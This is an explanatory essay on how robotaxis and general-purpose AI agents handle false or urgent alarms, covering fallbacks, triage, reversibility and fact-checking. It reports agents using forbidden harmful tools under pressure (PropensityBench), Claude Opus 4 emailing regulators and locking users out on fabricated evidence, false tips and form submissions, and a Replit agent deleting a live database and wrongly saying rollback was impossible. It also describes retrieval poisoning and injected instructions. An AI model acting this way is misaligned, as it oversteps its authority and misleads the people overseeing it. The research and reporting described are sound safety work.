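Companies could hire more reviewers to keep up with the cars' questions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). In the example, 50 reviewers would keep up with 100 requests a minute, but 30 of them would have nothing to do on most days, so it is cheaper to reduce the number of questions.

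Waymo has chosen this approach and can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the reason the signals are dark. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Waymo's product director as saying that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such signals. If this removed 70% of the requests in the example, 30 a minute would remain and no queue would form.

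A regional notice affects every car at once, so a mistaken or forged one could do more damage than a wrong answer to one car. The company can check the notice against the utility's outage reports, and each car can compare it with what its cameras detect. A car whose cameras show a working red light should stop at it, regardless of the notice.

A reviewer's answer can also apply to more than one car. If the 1,000 requests in those ten minutes concern only 50 junctions, and each answer stays valid for five minutes, the reviewers have to answer only 100 questions, or ten a minute, which is a quarter of what they can handle.

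Sharing answers also spreads mistakes, since each answer in the example guides ten cars on average. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Cars can share an answer to "Is this signal out of order?" because it will be the same in two minutes, but each car needs its own answer to "Is the way clear?" because a child may have stepped into the road since the last car crossed.

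### Answering the most harmful delays first

If reviewers take requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance may wait 15 minutes behind cars that are blocking no one. Suppose 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles. Answering those first would clear them all within 45 seconds and delay the others by no more than that. Reviewers should then answer cars that are holding up other robotaxis, since one answer may free several. Waymo told the city that it had created such a triage system, according to SFCTA, but declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity.

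The ranking should depend on facts that an attacker cannot easily fake, such as a car's position and the fire department's dispatch records. Ranking requests by how urgent they sound would put all the decoys at the front.

Firefighters who can see the obstruction also need a way to report it that bypasses the queue. In April 2026 California adopted rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can also order the cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The emergency provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

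The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised cars. They should shorten waits like the 53 minutes on hold, but answering a firefighter quickly does not by itself move a car that is still waiting for human confirmation. An order to leave an area can also be forged. It is still sensible for a car to obey at once, because the detours caused by a false order are less serious than the death that could result from ignoring a real one.

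### Taking the cars off the road earlier

Koopman said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The company told the March hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

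An alert about a surge in confirmation requests is useful because a request from one car at a dark signal may only indicate a broken bulb, while requests from 100 cars within a minute indicate a blackout. The company can then stop sending out more cars, which reduces later requests. Cars already on the road still have to get through the dark junctions to reach a depot, so suspending the service doesn't empty the queue at once.

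Waymo paused its service again on 18 November 2026, after cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. At least two cars still got stuck, though acting early probably limited the number. The storm did not test the fixes made after the blackout, because floods pose a different problem from dark traffic signals.

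### When no answer comes

On 20 December, a car that had asked for help stayed where it was by default. Waymo told the commission that its cars wait until someone answers. However, Waymo wrote to Markey that a car that loses contact with the staff can drive on and find a place to pull over. By that account, a car with no connection would have cleared the junction, while one with a good connection to an overloaded office stood still. The designers had planned for a lost connection but apparently not for a long queue of requests.

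How long a car should wait for a human answer depends on what the answer is worth. Suppose a human check prevents a $100,000 crash once in 20,000 crossings, so it is worth $5 on average, and a taxi stopped in a junction costs other road users $2 a minute. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer comes within two and a half minutes. At 40 answers a minute, a car with 600 requests ahead of it would wait 15 minutes, imposing $30 of delay to gain $5 of safety. The cars should stop asking when more than 100 requests are waiting, which happens in the second minute of the surge.

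A car that does not ask for confirmation can either cross on its own judgement or get out of the way and park. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, prefers the first option. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in the article carried by Mass Transit, that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to operate without the extra layer of confirmation. The 7,000 crossings support this only weakly. Even 7,000 crossings without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about one in 2,300. People had also confirmed some of the crossings, so they don't show how safely the cars cross alone. Until there is better evidence, parking is the more cautious default wherever a car can reach the kerb.

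International rules already require a default action for a simpler case. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver sits at the wheel. When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure "aimed at minimising risks in traffic". The car may stop on a hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest versions of this manoeuvre, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

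This rule avoids the open-ended wait of 20 December, but it addresses an easier problem. The system works only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Each car also sends its request to its own driver, so a thousand cars can send requests at once without forming a queue. By contrast, a city taxi that stops in its lane may block a crossing, a tram or a fire station.

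Smith, a law professor who works on the standard definitions of automated driving, has long argued that those definitions should set a minimum standard for a safe fallback. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not should count as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, instead of level 4, which does not. Reclassifying these cars would not clear them from the road, but it would prevent a company from claiming that a car stuck at a junction has reached safety.

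In June 2026 a UN body adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), monitor how the cars perform on real roads. A draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate because it does not imply that stopping the car minimises the risk.

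### A car that pulled over with a woman underneath

Pulling over can also be the wrong default. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and braked to a stop, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it carried out its usual manoeuvre for clearing the lane. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, Roy writes.

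Neither "stop when in doubt" nor "clear the road when in doubt" is safe as a general rule. The Cruise taxi harmed the woman further by moving after it had stopped, whereas the Waymo taxis did harm by staying still, because each one blocked a lane for everyone behind it. In 2010, each trading firm that paused similarly removed a buyer from a market that needed one.

The threshold from the payments example, F / (F + L), can help a car choose between moving and staying put. Suppose that moving with a person underneath causes $5m of harm (L) and that staying put when nobody is there causes $500 of delay (F). The car should stay if the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At a dark signal, where the car has touched nothing, the chance is far below that, so the car should clear the junction. After the car has hit a pedestrian, the chance is far above it, so the car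 should not move. Even if a fire engine were waiting behind and the delay cost $100,000, the threshold would rise only to about 2%.

A car that has just hit something should also go to the front of the queue for human help, because a person looking through its cameras may notice what the software has missed. But that person can help only if the car waits for an answer. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" confirmation from staff. That keeps the road clear when staff are overloaded, but it is dangerous if the software misjudges the location of the person who was hit, as Cruise's did.

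## General-purpose AI agents under false urgency

An agent with access to email, payments and a company's computers can receive an urgent message about almost anything. Unlike the designers of a driverless car, who can list most of the emergencies it will meet, the agent's developer can't write a rule for each case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published general principles instead.

### What developers tell their models

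Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model, Claude. It says Claude should view "appeals to special authority or urgency with appropriate skepticism" and often report them. Before acting on an approval with serious consequences, Claude should check it against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irrevocable. If another agent passes on an approval it had no power to give, Claude should treat this only as a report that someone approved.

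OpenAI (2025) warns in its Model Spec (27 October 2025 version) that a third party may mislead an agent, for example with instructions hidden in a website. The agent should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". By default, instructions in emails, web pages and files have no authority over the agent. In one example, the model should decline when a user who claims to work at OpenAI writes that a madman is on the loose and that the model must disregard all its policies at once.

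These rules work best against orders, but a false report of stolen keys contains no order. Anthropic's advice to check approvals against other information comes closer to requiring corroboration, but it applies more to permissions than to factual claims.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft for public consultation. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) adds that a model may not widen the goals of its task. Under this limit, an invoice-sorting agent that comes across a warning about thieves has no authority to take over the defence of the company's accounts, however alarming the warning is.

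### When nobody answers

The three companies agree that a person should approve dangerous steps, but differ on what an agent should do if that person is asleep.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid long waits for humans where it reasonably can, by making its choices clear and reversible and working on something else in the meantime. Claude should still be especially careful before a destructive action, because that is when waiting is most likely to be worth the delay.

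OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world. But agents may act only within a scope agreed with the user, which must include a shutdown timer or something similar so that the activity ends unless somebody renews it. Microsoft's draft is the strictest. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail its task rather than work around the rules.

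In the payments example, all three approaches would probably leave the keys active if the treasurer did not answer, but they could differ on the hold. An agent following Anthropic's advice has some reason to place the hold, because the company can lift it later. Under OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules, the decision depends more on whether the company has already allowed holds. If it hasn't, the agent does nothing and gives up the hold's expected value of $0.47m.

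None of the companies sets a probability at which an agent should act, and none could, because F and L differ between businesses. The company that deploys the agent has to decide in advance which provisional steps the agent may take alone.

### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pressure makes agents break rules they would normally keep. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two simulated tools that can complete it, one safe and one harmful. The researchers explicitly warn the agent not to use the harmful tool and describe the consequences. The agent calls the safe tool, which returns an error that is not the agent's fault. The agent then receives messages that increase the pressure, such as a shrinking time limit, and can keep trying, stop or use the harmful tool.

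The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, including lack of time, loss of money and shortage of resources, for a total of 5,874 tests. The agents chose the harmful tool in about 19% of cases without pressure and about 47% with it, and all six kinds of pressure raised the rate. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool least often, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases.

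Tool names also affected the model's behavior. OpenAI's o4-mini used harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names suggested danger and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless. One scenario replaced "force privilege escalation" in a tool's name with "enables direct log access" but kept the tool's function and warning the same. So the model responded partly to the wording, as the trading agent did when it read invented news that sounded like a breaking story.

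These percentages don't predict how often agents break rules at work. In the test, the safe tool always fails, so an agent can't finish any task without doing harm, and the models tested are more than a year old. The test also has the same gap as the trading experiments. Using the forbidden tool is always wrong, so an agent that ignored every deadline would get a perfect score.

Agents can also do damage without any deadline. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested five models in a sealed environment with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging service, and with simulated colleagues who sometimes wanted something harmful. On tasks that offered an opportunity for harm, the safest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, behaved unsafely in 51% of cases, and the least safe, o3-mini, in 73%. Time pressure therefore adds to an error rate that was already high for models of that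 generation.

### Acting on fabricated evidence

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety, describes a test in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and found documents suggesting that the company was falsifying clinical trial results. When instructed to act boldly and given the tools to do so, the model emailed regulators. In similar tests it sometimes locked users out of their systems. Anthropic warned that such actions could go wrong if someone gave the agent incomplete or misleading information.

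The evidence in the test was fabricated, and a competitor could fabricate the same evidence against a real company. The model had no independent source, yet it took a step the company could not reverse. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should now basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, and should raise concerns with the people it works for. This prevents the forgery from working, but Claude will also not report a genuine fraud to outsiders if its managers are committing it.

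Whether an agent reports misconduct also depends on its other options. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that telling agents to act morally made them much more likely to report misconduct to outsiders, while giving them more tools and a detailed workflow made them less likely to. A company can therefore reduce rash reports by giving an agent a named person to contact inside the company, and a false alarm to that person does no harm.

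Agents can raise false alarms even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has models run a simulated vending-machine business for months. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded, without checking, that the business had failed, and decided to close it. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the model took this for a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

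### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026 an agent's false report reached the Philadelphia police. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about old cases. Claude filled in the site's form to say it might know something about an unsolved murder.

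In this case Claude was the source of the unverified information, not the recipient of an urgent message, and the police had to decide what to do with it. They had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time, but they stressed that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

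A single false tip does little harm, but many could make the form useless. Suppose the police receive 100 tips a month through the form, and five are useful. Checking a tip costs $100 of a detective's time, and missing a useful one costs $10,000. The police should then check any tip with at least a 1% chance of being useful. If agents add 400 false tips a month that look like the rest, only 1% are useful and checking them just breaks even. If agents add more than that, the police would do better to ignore the form, even though they would miss the five useful tips.

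*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a second case that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. An instruction to stop is evidently not enough, but a program between the agent and the internet could let the agent read pages while blocking the type of request that submits a form. This would also block some harmless searches, because many websites send searches the same way. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

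### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams can act less safely than one agent working alone, even though each member can catch the others' mistakes. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem they more often ignored or deflected it.

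Psychologists have long known this pattern in people. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

A team of agents can do worse than one agent. In a hypothetical case, a lone agent checks an urgent message 80% of the time, while each agent in a team of four checks it 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the four checks is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If each agent that finds a problem mentions it only half the time, the chance that the team learns of it falls to 34%.

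Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not. In the example, a lead who checks as often as a lone agent raises the chance of a check to 90%, even if the other three agents behave as before. The lead should have a specific duty, such as confirming the sender and finding one independent source before anyone pays. The other agents then know they can't waive the check, and the lead knows that nobody else will do it.

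### Making actions reversible

A company can also reduce the cost of mistakes. If the company in the payments example could restore its keys within an hour, and this cut the cost of a false cancellation from $2m to $0.1m, the probability needed to justify cancelling would fall from 16.7% to 1%. At a probability of 9.3%, cancelling immediately would be worth $0.84m, compared with $0.58m for holding transfers while calling the fraud desk.

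Suppose an agent reads an email saying that a contractor is stealing customer records. The sender urges the agent to delete the contractor's account and files, pay a forensic firm and warn the customers. A well-designed system handles these requests in stages.

The agent first sorts the tool calls by whether the company can undo them. Reading a log changes nothing. Disabling an account is easy to undo, deleting files is easy to undo only if there is a copy, and neither the payment nor the warning is reliably reversible. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, and treats an unlabelled tool that changes data as potentially destructive. Its designers warn against trusting labels from unknown suppliers. The details of a call also matter, because the same command can delete one draft or every customer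 record.

The next step is a dry run, in which the tool lists what it would do without doing it. This can catch a mistake, such as a command that would delete 14,000 files when the agent expected to delete 40, but it can't show whether the contractor is a thief.

Before changing anything, the system takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the current state. Restoring it brings back the deleted files but also erases any work colleagues have saved since, so the snapshot should cover as little as possible. A snapshot may also miss some changes. For example, the checkpoints saved by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cover edits made with its own editing tools but not changes made through shell commands.

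When no snapshot can restore the old state, the system needs a compensating action, a new step that counteracts the original one. Garcia-Molina and Salem worked out the method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). Each step T₁, T₂, … Tₙ of a long job has a compensating step C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If the job fails after the third step, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order. A refund compensates for a payment, but the recipient of the payment may not cooperate.

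Delayed execution works for some of the remaining actions. The agent issues the order, but the system waits before carrying it out so that a person can cancel it. Gmail, for example, can delay outgoing mail by up to 30 seconds. The delay must end before the deadline, or the action will come too late whenever the alarm is true. If the forensic firm needs the money by 17:00, the system can schedule the payment for 16:55.

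Finally, a person approves whatever is left, which works only if there are few requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything soon stops reading them. Confining the agent to a sandbox, where its commands can reach only certain files and websites, had earlier cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use. The person can then give the remaining decisions more attention.

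### How well undo systems work

In *GoEx*, an early proposal for language-model agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it hard to judge a program's code before it runs but easier to judge the result afterwards. Their prototype therefore carries out the action, shows the user what happened and offers to undo it. For a database, it can keep the change provisional until the user accepts it, or have the model write a command that reverses it. For online services, the model looks for a request that reverses the first, such as deleting a message it has just posted. If an action can't be undone well, the prototype limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

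A model can get the reversing command wrong, and the risk grows with the number of steps to undo. If each reversing command works 98% of the time, the chance of fully undoing ten steps is 82%. The system should therefore test the reversing command on a copy before it allows the original action.

In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) tested a prototype that wrapped each of an agent's commands in a snapshot. It intercepted every high-risk command and restored every failed state, adding about 1.8 seconds (14.5%) per transaction. That delay hardly matters with a five-minute deadline, although it would add three minutes to a job of 100 commands. The tests were small and run in a laboratory, so the prototype could still fail on an unfamiliar system.

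*STRATUS* (2025) applied the idea to agents that repair cloud services. After each attempted repair, the system checks whether the service is healthier. If it is worse, an undo agent reverses the changes, and the repair agent tries something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Other design features may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that undo can make agents more effective as well as safer, because they can risk trying a repair that may not work.

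An agent may also be wrong about whether its own action is reversible. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake would affect only a copy.

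### What nobody can undo

The most common irreversible action is sending a message. Suppose the agent emails 50,000 customers that a thief has their records, and 5,000 of them read the email within ten minutes. Even if the company could then delete every copy, those 5,000 would already know what it said. Some would have harmlessly changed their passwords, but others might have called a journalist or sold the company's shares, and deleting the email would not reverse that.

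A correction is the usual compensating action, but not everyone who read the first message will read the correction, and it arrives after the contractor's name has been linked to a crime. Some leaks of secrets can't be fully undone either. A company can make a published password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a patient's diagnosis.

An agent should therefore treat any message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the email program has a recall button. It can write the message and leave it in the outbox for approval, or send it first to one person who can judge it. If neither is possible before the deadline, it can send a weaker message that will still be accurate if the alarm proves false, such as "We have received an unconfirmed report of a data theft and are checking it. Please do not reuse your password elsewhere." Most of the protection comes from the password advice,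 which is useful even if no theft occurred.

Staying silent can be just as irreversible, as with the hidden flood video. An agent that may only send approved messages would respond badly to a report that a dam is failing, so its owner should arrange beforehand for it to contact the emergency services, whose staff can check the dam and decide whether to warn the public. Anthropic already wants Claude to direct users to emergency services when life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business that deploys it. Giving someone an emergency number is worthwhile even when the emergency is very unlikely to be real.

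### Letting the agent check the facts

An agent can also try to verify the message itself, but rereading it is not enough. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models review their own answers without outside information. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but they still cannot determine whether an email's sender told the truth by reasoning about the email alone. Like the treasurer who sees only the same message, the agent needs new evidence.

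*Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, a system that looks for such evidence with a search engine. It splits a text into individual facts, runs several searches for each one and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. It cost $0.19 per text, compared with $4 for human checkers.

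SAFE had no time limit, but Akhtar and colleagues (2025) set one in the second *AVeriTeC* shared task, a competition to check claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Systems had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The winner scored about 33%, counting only claims for which it found adequate evidence and reached the right verdict. A larger model with more hardware would do better, but people had already had time to write about the claims in the competition, whereas an urgent claim may be only two minutes old.

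A fast check is useful only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the payments agent can finish a check in one minute, and cancels the keys only if the check finds the message true. If the check is right nine times in ten for both true and false messages, it is worth $0.65m, more than any option in the original table. If it is right seven times in ten, it is worth $0.10m, much less than the hold. An agent that can't measure its own accuracy on such messages should place the hold first and check afterwards.

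An agent can save time by checking only the fact on which the decision depends. If a message says that keys have been stolen, finding an entry for an unknown machine in the company's own log is more useful than confirming every other claim in the message. The log is also harder to forge than a web page, which a forger who expects the agent to search the web can publish before sending the message. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of millions of documents, and the models that searched it gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time.

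An agent can also misread a search that finds nothing. Suppose only a fifth of genuine thefts leave a trace on the web within five minutes, and false reports never do. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the message is true falls only from 9.3% to 7.5%. An agent that treats "no evidence found" as "false" would lift the hold at 14:04, a minute before the thieves send the money.
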